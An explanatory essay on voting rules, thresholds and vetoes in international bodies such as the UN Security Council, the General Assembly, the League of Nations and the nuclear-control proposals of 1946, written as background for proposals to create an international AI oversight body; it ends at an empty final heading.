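# Voting and veto rules in international bodies that both advise and enforce, and their use in proposals for an AI oversight body

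## Recommendations, binding decisions and the votes they need

An international organisation is a body that states set up by treaty to decide some matters together. Most mainly advise, which means that their members vote on a text and governments then choose whether to follow it. Some can also coerce, by ordering sanctions, suspending a member's rights or sending inspectors to a country that does not want them. Advice and coercion usually need different votes, and these rules determine who can start a coercive measure and who can stop it. The rules now matter in practice to people who want an international body to oversee frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), because many of their proposals use an older institution as a model.

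### What a decision does to states

If a treaty body concludes that a member is hiding a weapons plant, it can adopt a *recommendation* that the other members stop selling that country machine parts, but each of them may lawfully go on selling. A *binding decision* to stop the sales legally obliges every member to comply, whether or not it voted in favour. An *enforcement measure* is a binding or collective step meant to compel or punish, such as an embargo, a suspension of the country's rights in the organisation, or an inspection that it cannot refuse. Some binding decisions are enforcement measures, but others, such as the adoption of a technical standard, punish no one. Enforcement can also be voluntary, as when a dozen states together carry out a recommended embargo, which can do considerable damage.

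Recommendations matter partly because they are public. A recorded vote shows a government's trading partners and its own citizens how many states think it has broken the rules. A recommendation also helps states that already want to act justify doing so. A government that cuts off trade can point to the judgment of a whole organisation, although this does not by itself excuse the breach of another treaty. The Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor between the wars, went further by protecting states that followed certain recommendations. Under Article 15, members promised not to go to war with a party to a dispute that complied with the recommendations in a Council report, provided that every Council member outside the dispute had agreed to the report. If a body with stronger powers takes up a case later, it can also start from findings that many states have already accepted.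 These effects depend on states being willing to act, and a recommendation helps little if the accused country's main suppliers voted against it.

States founding an international body can accept less voting power if its decisions will not bind them. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), by the research group Forethought, gives the example of the UN General Assembly, where powerful states foresaw that the majority would often outvote them and made sure that resolutions would not be binding. Forethought calls the survey a rough note and took much of its detail from conversations with language models, so it is more reliable on general patterns than on the wording of any treaty.

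### The choices inside a voting rule

A voting rule has to specify who votes, how many votes each member has, what share of the votes a decision needs, and what happens if the members don't reach a decision.

Often only some of a body's members vote on a decision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, has a General Conference of all its member states, but only the 35 states on its Board of Governors vote on the Board's decisions. Votes may be equal or weighted by financial contribution, trade or population. At ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, Europe holds about 45 per cent of the votes and the six other partners about 9 per cent each, in line with their contributions.

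In most bodies a failed vote leaves things as they were, which favours members who prefer the status quo, but founders can set a different default. Intelsat, a satellite organisation that began in 1964 with mostly Western members, at first required either unanimity or the votes of the United States plus another 12.5 per cent for key decisions, and that extra share could not be reached without some European votes. If sixty days passed without agreement, the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent for matters such as the budget, contracts and launches. At that level, as Forethought points out, the United States no longer needed any European support, so delay favoured the United States, the largest member.

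The main terms are these:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes | 8 votes out of 15 |
| Qualified majority | Any required share above one half | Three quarters of the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can waive a member's obligation |
| Consensus | Adoption without a vote because no member present formally objects | The WTO's normal way of deciding |
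| Veto | The power of one member, acting alone, to stop a decision that otherwise has enough votes | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have one |
| Present and voting | A way of counting that leaves out absences and abstentions | In a body of 100, a vote of 40 to 20 reaches two thirds |
| Weighted voting | Members hold different numbers of votes | At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), votes largely follow economic size |
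| Grouped voting | Members sit in groups, and a majority within one group can block | The Council of the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining |
| Reverse vote | A measure takes effect unless a stated majority, or every member, votes to stop it | A WTO dispute ruling stands unless the members agree by consensus to reject it |

Consensus is the hardest of these to define. Under the WTO's definition, members who stay silent, abstain or are absent do not block a text. Practice in the General Assembly is less settled. Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, cites a resolution on an IAEA report that went to a recorded vote although no state opposed it. The vote was 146 in favour, with five states abstaining to put their disapproval on record. At the UN conference on the law of the sea in the 1970s, delegates could vote on the substance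 only after deciding, by a two-thirds majority, that all efforts at consensus had failed.

Whether the rules allow a vote when consensus fails matters more than how they define consensus. Where they allow one, a lone objector can force a vote but will probably lose it, so states bargain in what Lockwood Payton calls "the shadow of the vote". For this reason Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, considers consensus much less obstructive than a formal unanimity rule. Where the rules allow no vote, a single objection blocks the decision, so every member has a veto.

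### Counting the votes that block

Let *n* be the number of votes in a body and *k* the number that a decision needs. If *b* members withhold their support, *n − b* votes remain, and the decision fails as soon as that figure drops below *k*. The smallest group that can stop a decision, the *blocking minority*, is therefore *n − k + 1*. For 15 members with one vote each:

| Votes needed | Share of all members | Votes that can block |
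|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53% | 8 |
| 10 | 67% | 6 |
| 12 | 80% | 4 |
| 15 | 100% | 1 |

Each vote added to the threshold reduces the number of members needed to block a decision by one, until under unanimity any member can block it alone. This relationship does not describe a veto held only by certain members, because the effect of a no vote then depends on which state casts it.

A threshold also means little unless we know what it is a share of. Vermeule (2005) makes this point about legislatures in *Absolute Voting Rules*, and the same arithmetic applies when states vote. Suppose that, of the same 15 members, seven vote yes, three vote no, two are present but abstain, and three are absent.

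| Basis of the count | Total | Simple majority | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 15 | needs 8: fails | needs 10: fails |
| Members present | 12 | needs 7: passes | needs 8: fails |
| Members present and voting | 10 | needs 6: passes | needs 7: passes |

When a voting rule counts all members, an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. If a decision needs *k* votes from *n* members and *a* members abstain or are absent, *n − k + 1 − a* votes against are enough to block it. In a body of fifteen where a decision needs ten votes, five abstentions therefore allow a single vote against to defeat it. When the rule counts only members present and voting, the same five abstentions reduce the total to ten. A two-thirds majority is then seven votes, which is less than a simple majority of all fifteen members, and blocking takes four votes against.

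These rules create different incentives. Under an all-members rule, as Vermeule notes, a voter can help defeat a measure by not voting, without openly opposing it, and can always claim to have been busy or undecided. This is useful to a small state caught between an accused neighbour and a powerful accuser. Under a present-and-voting rule, the same state makes the measure easier to pass by not voting. The quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, is then the only limit on how few votes can carry a measure. If a body of 100 has a quorum of 51, and only 51 members attend and all vote, 26 votes are enough for a simple majority and 34 for two thirds.

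### Why coercion should need more votes

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) treats the choice of a voting threshold as a trade-off between decision costs and exploitation costs. Decision costs, the costs of reaching agreement, rise with the threshold because more states must agree. Exploitation costs, the losses a state expects from decisions taken against its interests, fall as the threshold rises because a majority can outvote fewer states. Posner and Sykes find all the major voting systems unsatisfactory in some respect. They attribute this more to the difficulty of designing a rule that both permits efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests than to great powers or the weakness of international law.

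The reasoning goes back to Buchanan and Tullock's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), which considers individual citizens. A person whose consent is required for every decision can block any that would harm them, so exploitation costs fall to zero at unanimity. Decision costs rise slowly at first, then very steeply, as more people must agree. While a proposal needs only some of the members, its backers can respond to an excessive demand by seeking another member's vote instead. Once it needs everyone, any member can hold out for most of the gain by withholding consent. Buchanan and Tullock also count the bargains that never happen as part of the cost.

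We should therefore expect more coercive decisions to need more votes. Let *E(k)* be exploitation costs and *D(k)* decision costs when *k* votes are needed, and let *s* be the harm that a hostile decision can do. A state choosing a rule in advance, without knowing which side it will be on, wants the *k* that minimizes *s·E(k) + D(k)*. At that threshold, requiring one more vote would reduce expected harm from exploitation by about as much as it would raise decision costs. If *s* rises, the reduction grows while decision costs stay the same, so the best threshold rises. As an invented example, suppose a body has 15 members, *E(k)* is 15 − *k* and *D(k)* is *k*²/2. The total is then lowest at *k* = *s*, so the best threshold is eight votes when *s* is 8 and twelve when *s* is 12.

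A state can ignore a recommendation, so *s* is small. A binding decision raises *s*, and sanctions raise it further. Voting thresholds should therefore rise with the degree of coercion. Buchanan and Tullock reach a similar result for property rights. They argue that a person whom collective action could severely harm will accept only a rule close to unanimity, and may otherwise prefer no collective power at all. Forethought reports a broadly consistent pattern, in which the strictest rules mostly apply to money, security and treaty amendments.

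A separate argument for high thresholds is that there is no world police to enforce collective decisions. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli model an organisation whose members cannot be forced to follow its decisions, and find that unanimity is the best system under a wide range of conditions. The argument applies best to decisions that need the outvoted state's cooperation. It is weaker for an embargo, which other states can carry out without the target's help. Exit clauses can also protect outvoted states. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans examined organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found these clauses more common in those that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that require unanimity. However, a right to leave does little for the other members if the state that leaves is the one they wanted to restrain.

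The expectation may fail because the accused state has a vote. In a body of 15, an accused member needs seven allies to block a decision that requires eight votes, three allies if it requires twelve, and none if it requires unanimity. A high threshold therefore protects guilty members as well as those accused unjustly, and founders who want a credible penalty have reason to keep the threshold moderate or to take away the accused state's vote.

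The League of Nations faced this problem in 1925, when Britain and Turkey disputed the northern border of Iraq. The League's Council normally needed unanimity. In *Interpretation of the Treaty of Lausanne, Article 3, paragraph 2* (1925), the Permanent Court of International Justice advised that unanimity was still necessary but that the two disputants' votes did not count towards it, citing the rule that "no one can be judge in his own suit". The Spectator (1925) reported that when the Council voted on whether to adopt the opinion, the British representative did not vote, while the Turkish delegate made a show of voting and the Council did not count his vote. In *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ’s interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019), the lawyer Valentin Jeutner argues that the rule belongs in courtrooms, whereas Council members were politicians speaking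 for their countries. He argues that a political body that applied the rule consistently could never count the vote of any state with a stake in the outcome. He adds that the opinion drove Turkey out of the proceedings, and that the Council itself did not follow the Court's reasoning when Japan invaded China in 1931. Excluding an accused state's vote therefore prevents it from blocking a decision, but may lead it to stop participating in the body.

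The expectation also fails where a measure takes effect by default. If *m* of *n* members must vote to stop it, any *n − m + 1* members can ensure it takes effect by withholding their votes. Where stopping a penalty takes all 15 members of a body, one member can preserve it, and that member can be the state that requested it. This unanimity rule is therefore close to the harshest for the accused, although it would seem the most cautious if judged by its threshold alone.

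### From unanimity to majority voting

Nineteenth-century diplomats assumed that a sovereign state could not be outvoted. Sabel (2006), in *Majority required*, names the technical unions as the only formal exceptions, among them the International Telegraph Union, which the United Nations Office at Geneva's *Historical Background* (2025) dates to 1865. These unions had narrow powers and their delegates were largely technical experts, so governments risked little by giving up the veto, much as the trade-off would predict. According to Zamora, the commission for navigation on the Rhine was already using weighted voting early in the century to choose its chief inspector. Political conferences moved more slowly. The Hague peace conference of 1899 worked by "unanimity less two votes", but its successor in 1907 still adopted its final decisions unanimously, with the doubters abstaining or recording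 reservations. When the League's founders drafted its Covenant after the First World War, the British delegate Lord Robert Cecil declared that "all international decisions must by the nature ...". In practice the League increasingly used majority procedures, and the International Labour Organization had majority voting from the start. The settlement at the end of the Second World War gave the IMF and the World Bank weighted votes and most of the UN majority voting, but the five permanent members of the Security Council kept a veto in the organ that could order sanctions.

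## The United Nations: majority advice and vetoed enforcement

Under the United Nations Charter, two organs share responsibility for peace and security. Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, which can advise governments but cannot order them to act. The Security Council has fifteen members and can order sanctions or take military action, provided that none of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against. The same five can also veto most of the Council's advice, so a recommendation usually needs as much formal support as a binding order.

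### What the General Assembly can do

Article 10 allows the Assembly to discuss anything within the scope of the Charter and to make recommendations to member states, the Council or both. Articles 11, 13 and 14 name particular subjects, including disarmament, the development of international law, human rights, and any situation likely to damage friendly relations between states. To protect the Council's role, Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer a question to the Council if "action is necessary", and Article 12 bars it from making a recommendation on a dispute that the Council is handling unless the Council asks for one. Under Article 35, any member can bring a dispute to either organ on its own.

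Article 18 requires a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting for recommendations on peace and security, elections to the Council, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget. Most other questions need only a simple majority. Two thirds is 129 votes if all 193 members vote, but 89 if 60 of them abstain or stay away.

The Assembly also has some powers that go beyond advice, mostly over money. Members must pay the share of the UN's expenses that the Assembly assigns them. Under Article 19, a state that falls two full years behind on its contributions automatically loses its vote in the Assembly, although the Assembly can restore the vote if the state could not avoid falling behind. The Assembly can suspend or expel a member only on the Council's recommendation, so a permanent member can veto either penalty against itself or an ally.

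### What the Security Council can recommend and order

Chapter VI of the Charter deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes. The Council can investigate whether a dispute is likely to endanger peace, call on the parties to negotiate or use another peaceful method, and recommend a procedure or the terms of a settlement.

Under Article 39 of Chapter VII, which deals with coercion, the Council first determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then make a recommendation or decide on enforcement measures. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications and breaking off diplomatic relations. If the Council considers these inadequate, Article 42 allows it to act with air, sea or land forces. The founders expected members to supply the troops under agreements that each state would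 negotiate and ratify, so a government would have to send soldiers only on terms it had accepted.

The Council's orders bind states because all UN members agree in Article 25 "to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". The article does not define "decisions", and it is in Chapter V, not the chapter on enforcement. This left open whether a resolution could bind states without imposing sanctions.

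The question mattered in Namibia, then called South West Africa, where South Africa stayed on after the Assembly had terminated its mandate to govern. In 1970 the Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal and asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, what legal consequences followed for other states. The court answered in its advisory opinion *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971) that states were obliged to recognise that the presence was illegal. A declaration of illegality is not among the measures listed in Articles 41 and 42, so the opinion supports the view that the Council can create legal duties without ordering sanctions or force. This gives permanent members a reason to protect their veto even over texts that contain no penalty.

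### Nine votes and five vetoes

Under Article 27, the Council's procedural decisions need nine votes from any members. Decisions on "all other matters", which include recommendations, need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In 1953, for example, a Soviet veto stopped the Council from recommending the Canadian Lester Pearson as UN Secretary-General.

| Measure | Votes needed | Who can stop it |
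|---|---|---|
| Assembly recommendation on peace and security | Two thirds of members present and voting | More than a third of those voting |
| Council decision on procedure | 9 of 15 | Any seven members |
| Council recommendation under Chapter VI | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against | Any seven members, or one permanent member that is not a party to the dispute |
| Sanctions or force under Chapter VII | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against | Any seven members, or any permanent member, including the target |
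| Suspension or expulsion from the UN | Council recommendation, then two thirds of Assembly members present and voting | Any seven Council members, one permanent member, or more than a third of those voting in the Assembly |

Voting thresholds rise with the degree of coercion, as the trade-off between decision costs and exploitation costs would predict, but the increase occurs between the Assembly and the Council. Within the Council, the voting rule is the same for advice and orders, except that a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council advises on settling it but may vote when the Council issues orders. The veto also constrains other bodies that rely on the Council. The IAEA, for example, can report a state to the Council, but any permanent member can veto the sanctions that might follow.

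The ten elected members also have some power to block. Any seven Council members can defeat a decision by withholding their support, so the permanent five need at least four elected members to pass anything. When the UN began, the Council had eleven members and needed seven votes, so its six elected members could not pass a resolution alone. Today nine of the ten elected members can, if all five permanent members abstain.

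That possibility depends on a practice that is hard to reconcile with Article 27. Read literally, the article's phrase "concurring votes" means that all five permanent members must vote in favour, but the Council has never insisted on this. The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official record of the Council's early voting, lists 64 apparently substantive decisions between 1946 and 1954 on which at least one permanent member abstained. All five permanent members endorsed the practice, but some elected members had doubts. When the Council recommended Israel's admission in March 1949, by nine votes to one with a permanent member abstaining, they objected that the Council could not change the Charter by inventing its own principles, though nobody formally challenged the result. The United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* now describes abstention as an option for a permanent member that does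 not fully agree with a text but does not want to veto it.

During the Korean War, Security Council members disagreed over whether a permanent member's absence could block a decision. The Soviet Union boycotted the Council from January to August 1950 because the government on Taiwan, not the People's Republic, held China's seat. While it was away, the Council adopted its resolutions on the attack on South Korea. The Soviet Union argued that these were illegal because two permanent members, itself and the rightful China, had been missing. Other members replied that an absence counted as an abstention, which does not block a decision. This view prevailed, so a permanent member must attend and vote no to stop a decision.

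### The bargain of 1945

The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on the voting formula at Yalta in February 1945. At the San Francisco conference, which drafted the Charter later that year, they and China defended it in a joint statement that France also endorsed. The four governments argued that the permanent members would carry the main responsibility for keeping the peace and "could not be expected" to act on decisions they had disagreed with. According to *Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, a non-profit organisation that follows the Council's work, the founders gave the major powers a veto partly to secure their commitment, because the League of Nations had faltered without the United States.

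A second argument for the veto was that it would keep the Council from starting a war between the great powers. Without it, a Council majority could order force against one of them, and carrying out the order would mean fighting a major war in the UN's name. But the veto also means that the Council can never lawfully coerce the states most able to threaten the peace.

Neither argument explains why the veto should also cover advice, which forces nobody to act. The joint statement justified this by describing a "chain of events". According to the statement, an investigation might aggravate a dispute, and if it showed that the dispute endangered peace, the Council would have to take further steps. Even a recommendation that all the parties wanted could start a process that the Council could abandon only by failing in its duty. The weakness of this argument is that a permanent member could still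 veto enforcement. A veto over the earlier steps adds protection from the political pressure that the member would face if it blocked sanctions after the Council had formally found a danger.

Some smaller states argued that the veto violated the sovereign equality of states, and that naming permanent members in the Charter would make it hard for the UN to adapt as power shifted. Some also fought hard against extending the veto to the peaceful settlement of disputes. They lost on every point because the major powers would not join without the veto. Security Council Report recounts that the US senator Tom Connally told delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his copy of the draft.

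The sponsors' best reply was a comparison with the League, whose unanimity rule had applied to both permanent and elected Council members. Article 15 of the Covenant excluded the votes of the parties to a dispute, but the League handled most disputes under Article 11, where those votes counted. The sponsors could therefore say they were giving the great powers no new right and making the new Council harder to obstruct. This was true, but elected members lost a protection that permanent members kept. Any member of the League Council could block a decision that harmed it, while an elected member under the Charter needs six others to do so.

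### Voting in one's own case

Under Article 27(3) of the Charter, a Council member that is a party to a dispute must abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, but not from those under Chapter VII. A permanent member therefore may not vote on a recommendation that it submit a border dispute to a court, but it can veto an embargo against it for invading its neighbour. The Charter thus applies the maxim that nobody may judge their own case to advice but not to enforcement. The League's court had applied the same maxim to a unanimity rule in 1925.

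The difference follows from the bargain of 1945. The great powers most wanted protection from sanctions against themselves, and a duty to abstain would have removed it. The difference also creates an awkward choice for drafters. A stronger text may put more pressure on the accused state, but moving the text from Chapter VI to Chapter VII allows that state to vote on it.

Members mostly respected the duty to abstain in the first years and then largely stopped. Security Council Report lists eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, four by India, three by the United Kingdom and one by Egypt. The lawyer Enrico Milano counted sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. Since 1960 compliance has been extremely rare. In 1960 Argentina cited the rule when it abstained on a resolution about the removal of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from its territory to Israel. In 1980 the United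 Kingdom did not take part in a vote on Southern Rhodesia, which it was then administering, but did not cite the rule as its reason.

The decline is partly because it is hard to say who is a party to a dispute. In 1951 Egypt argued that five of the Council's eleven members (France, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States) should abstain on Israel's complaint about shipping in the Suez Canal, because they had sent Egypt similar complaints. The five answered that only Egypt and Israel were parties, and that a Council which excluded every interested state would be paralysed. Five abstentions would indeed have blocked the resolution, leaving at most six votes in favour when it needed seven. All five voted for it, and the Council never asked the International Court of Justice for the ruling that Egypt wanted.

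Members can also call a matter a "situation" rather than a dispute, and the duty to abstain may not apply to situations. When Syria and Lebanon complained about France and the United Kingdom in 1946, some members pointed out that if the choice between the two words were open to veto, a permanent member could use its veto to escape the duty. The Council avoided deciding. France and the United Kingdom denied that there was a dispute but agreed to abstain.

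Russia's vetoes on Ukraine have revived the argument over the duty to abstain. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft declaring the planned referendum in Crimea invalid, and no Council member objected in the debate that it should have abstained. Security Council Report suggests that some elected members may not have known the rule well, and that the other permanent members may have feared setting a precedent for themselves. After Russia vetoed a draft deploring its invasion in February 2022, Norway said that Russia, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained in the spirit of the Charter. The Pact for the Future, a declaration the Assembly adopted in 2024, calls for full adherence to Article 27(3). The legal scholar Akira Kato argues that the duty remains in force because states have never tacitly agreed to end it. However, the duty has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and the Council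 still counts the votes of members who ignore it.

### Deciding what is procedural

Since the veto does not apply to procedural questions, a permanent member gains by having a question classed as substantive. Under the sponsors' statement of 1945, if members disagreed about whether a matter was procedural, that decision would itself need the permanent members' consent. A permanent member can therefore use a *double veto*, first vetoing the proposal to treat a matter as procedural and then vetoing the matter itself.

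The Soviet Union used the double veto in May 1948, when Chile proposed a sub-committee to hear evidence on the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. Supporters said the draft was procedural because it set up a working body, while opponents said it was substantive because it began an investigation. Eight members voted to treat it as procedural and two voted against. The French president of the Council ruled that the draft was substantive because one of the two, the Soviet Union, was a permanent member. Four elected members challenged his ruling, arguing that the 1945 statement did not bind states that had never signed it. Six members voted to overrule him, one fewer than they needed. The draft then received nine votes to two, but failed because the Soviet Union voted against it.

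Two years later the same tactic failed. Ecuador proposed inviting the People's Republic of China to a debate on Taiwan, and the Council voted seven to three in favour, with two permanent members against. Nine members then agreed that the invitation was procedural. The representative of the Chinese government on Taiwan voted against and claimed a veto, but the British president ruled that the decision stood. He put the challenge to his ruling to a vote, and no member voted for it, voted against it or abstained.

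A president's ruling stands unless the Council overrules it, so it works like a reverse vote. This default helped the veto in 1948 but defeated one in 1950. The United Nations lists five occasions up to 1954 when the Council voted on whether a matter was procedural. A permanent member's opposition decided three of them, and in a fourth the proposal fell short of seven votes anyway. The double veto was therefore powerful but not absolute, since it depended on who was presiding and how much support the objector had.

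The Assembly tried to narrow the dispute in 1949 by recommending that the Council treat 35 kinds of decision as procedural, including the creation of subsidiary bodies and requests for the Assembly's advice. Disagreements continued, but practice gradually settled many of them. According to Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* (2024), the Council now accepts that the agenda, the timing of meetings, invitations to speakers and calls for an emergency session of the Assembly are procedural. No single permanent member can therefore keep a subject off the agenda, whether it is a war or, as in 2026, artificial intelligence.

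Nine votes can still be hard to get. Of twelve proposals that went to a procedural vote between 2014 and February 2020, six failed and four passed with exactly nine. Sometimes nine or more members signed a written request in advance to ensure the result.

### How the permanent members have used the veto

By the end of 2025 the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments, according to Security Council Report. The total includes two vetoes on the choice of a Secretary-General, which the Council's official communiqués did not attribute to a country.

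| Permanent member | Vetoes, 1946–2025 | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 155 | Many early vetoes blocked new UN members; since 2011, 18 have concerned Syria |
| United States | 94 | First veto in 1970; most often used on texts it considers harmful to Israel |
| United Kingdom | 30 | Often on southern Africa; none since 1989 |
| China (both governments) | 21 | All 15 vetoes since 2007 cast together with Russia |
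| France | 18 | Often on southern Africa; none since 1989 |

Permanent members have used the veto to protect other governments as well as themselves. American vetoes shielded Israel and many Russian vetoes shielded Syria, so the duty to abstain would have prevented fewer vetoes than its supporters might hope. Smaller countries without a determined protector were more exposed to enforcement. During the Cold War the Council imposed mandatory sanctions on only two countries, Southern Rhodesia from 1966 and South Africa from 1977, and in both cases Western permanent members vetoed other measures before or after the sanctions began.

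Use of the veto fell to its lowest level in the 1990s, when it stopped ten drafts, and has since risen. Between 1990 and 2014, permanent members cast 36 vetoes on 30 drafts. In the ten years from 2015, they cast 47 on 37 drafts, including seven drafts in 2024, the most in a year since 1986.

These figures understate the veto's effect, because governments often drop or dilute a text when they expect a veto. Diplomats call this the "pocket veto". Security Council Report proposes that a think tank or university document veto threats, but accepts that some would be hard to verify because a permanent member may deny making them. States rarely design around the veto, although they did so for the sanctions on Iran.

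### Ways round a blocked Council

When the Council deadlocked over Korea in 1950, the Assembly adopted resolution 377 (V), known as *Uniting for Peace*. If disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting, the Assembly takes up the matter at once and can recommend collective measures, including armed force in response to aggression or another breach of the peace. If the Assembly is not in session, it can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours. Either nine Council members, in a procedural vote that nobody can veto, or a majority of the Assembly's members can call the session. The Assembly's recommendations need the support of two thirds of the members present and voting.

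The Uniting for Peace procedure moves a case from the Security Council to the General Assembly but does not give the Assembly the Council's power to make binding decisions. The Council has used it eight times and the Assembly five. The Assembly has used it to make a recommendation about force only once, in February 1951, when it called on states to assist the UN action in Korea. Scholars disagree about whether that call added anything to what the Council had already approved.

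For example, on 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a Council draft that deplored its invasion of Ukraine. Other members then referred the matter to the Assembly, the first such referral since 1982. Russia could vote against the referral but not veto it, because the vote was procedural. On 2 March the Assembly adopted a resolution deploring Russia's aggression.

The practical effects of the Assembly's resolutions depended on whose cooperation they needed. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended an international register of the damage that Russia had caused. Six months later the Council of Europe, a regional human rights organisation, set one up in The Hague, which European governments could do without Russia. The Assembly later demanded that Russia return the Ukrainian children it had deported, but their return depended on Russia complying.

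The Assembly has followed a similar course on Palestine. Its emergency session on the issue first met in 1997 and has resumed several times since the war in Gaza began in October 2023. The Assembly called for a conference on a two-state solution, which met in July 2025, and in September it endorsed the conference's declaration by 142 votes to 10, with 12 abstentions. More than two thirds of all UN members voted in favour.

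The lawyer Larry Johnson argues that the General Assembly no longer needs Uniting for Peace. In 1950, the procedure was useful because the Assembly did not sit all year and Article 12 stopped it from making recommendations on disputes before the Security Council. The Assembly now meets throughout the year and routinely addresses matters that the Council is also considering. In 2016, for example, it created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria without using the procedure. According to Johnson, the International Court of Justice took the view in 2004 that only coercive action is reserved for the Council.

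The newest measure, resolution 76/262, makes the veto more visible without trying to get around it. Liechtenstein initiated it, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 April 2022, two months after the invasion of Ukraine. The Assembly must now debate the situation within ten working days of any veto by a permanent member, unless it is already meeting on the same situation in an emergency session. The resolution also invites the Council to send a report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate. Members that cast a veto may speak first but do not have to speak, though so far all have done so. The 83 co-sponsors included France, the United Kingdom and the United States. France and the United Kingdom gave up little by supporting it, since neither had used a veto since 1989.

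Security Council Report lists thirteen of these debates up to the end of 2025. It says the resolution has made the permanent members more accountable but has not reduced the number of vetoes. Some members see indirect benefits. Denmark suggested that pressure from the elected members may have helped the Council renew cross-border aid to Syria after a Russian veto in July 2022. Russia has defended the veto in these debates as a right that should push Council members towards compromise.

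### Proposals to restrain the veto

Abolishing or limiting the veto in the Charter would require the permanent members' consent. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly's members and ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Security Council Report therefore expects no change in the near future and concentrates on measures that don't require amending the Charter.

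Voluntary pledges have attracted the most support. France and Mexico proposed in 2015 that the permanent members agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states have backed the idea. A separate code of conduct from the same year, which 130 member states support, commits any state serving on the Council not to vote against a "credible" draft to stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The United Kingdom made its support conditional on the word "credible", perhaps from concern that states might use such drafts for other political purposes. Among the permanent members, France backs both pledges and the United Kingdom backs only the second. China, Russia and the United States, which have cast every veto since 1989, back neither.

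Some lawyers argue that the law already limits the veto. Jennifer Trahan maintains that vetoing action against atrocities can violate the Charter's purposes and treaties such as the Genocide Convention, and she has suggested that the Assembly ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion. Sceptics reply that when world leaders endorsed a responsibility to protect populations in 2005, they worded their declaration to avoid giving the Council a legal duty to act.

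Reviving the duty to abstain might be less ambitious, since the rule is already in the Charter. Drafters could cite Chapter VI whenever they intend the duty to apply, which would make it harder for a party to claim that it was voting under Chapter VII. States could also promise in advance to abstain from votes on their own disputes. A resolution defining a "dispute" and a "party" would help more, but the permanent members have little reason to let the Council adopt one. The Assembly could adopt its own definitions without their consent, but these would not bind the Council, and states might weaken the wording to reach agreement. The Assembly could instead ask the Court to interpret Article 27(3), which would leave the judges, rather than governments, to decide what the rule means.

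## Nuclear control: the Baruch Plan and the International Atomic Energy Agency

In January 1946, the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to recommend how to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, wanted a treaty under which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union refused, and no treaty followed. The IAEA opened in 1957. Its Board can declare by simple majority that a state has broken its nuclear obligations, but only the Security Council can order UN sanctions, which permanent members can still veto.

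### Baruch's demand and Gromyko's reply

Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the Commission, presented his government's proposal on 14 June 1946 in a speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. It would run the plants that produce bomb fuel, survey the world's uranium and thorium, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working and the treaty had fixed penalties for breaking it.

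Baruch wanted the treaty to list five offences, from possessing a bomb to running a dangerous project without the Authority's licence, and to make punishment as immediate and certain as possible. He therefore opposed the veto over Council sanctions, telling the Commission, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He confined this demand to atomic energy and justified it by the need for speed. Once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

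Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later with his own draft treaty. It would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require the destruction of existing stocks, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). The draft created no international authority and left each government to punish violations under its own laws.

On 30 December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American proposals, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and nobody voted against, according to a newspaper account of the meeting (Kihss, 1946). The Commission's report recommended that a wilful violator should have "no legal right by 'veto' or otherwise" to escape the consequences, in the wording preserved by the National Library of New Zealand.

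Gromyko objected that this contradicted the Charter and undermined the great-power unanimity on which the Council's work rested. But he accepted that the control and inspection bodies should decide by majority "in appropriate cases". The two governments therefore broadly agreed on how these bodies should vote, but disagreed on whether a great power could veto punishments.

Other delegations looked for a way to separate the veto from the rest of the plan. Some had tried to reword the veto clauses to the same effect without using the word "veto". The Netherlands suggested a separate vote on those clauses, then dropped the idea, and Gromyko asked the Commission to consider the American proposals item by item. Baruch instead moved the adoption of the whole report. It received ten votes, but it was only a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held the veto that the report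 proposed to limit, and no majority could make the Soviet Union sign the treaty.

### Would removing the veto have mattered?

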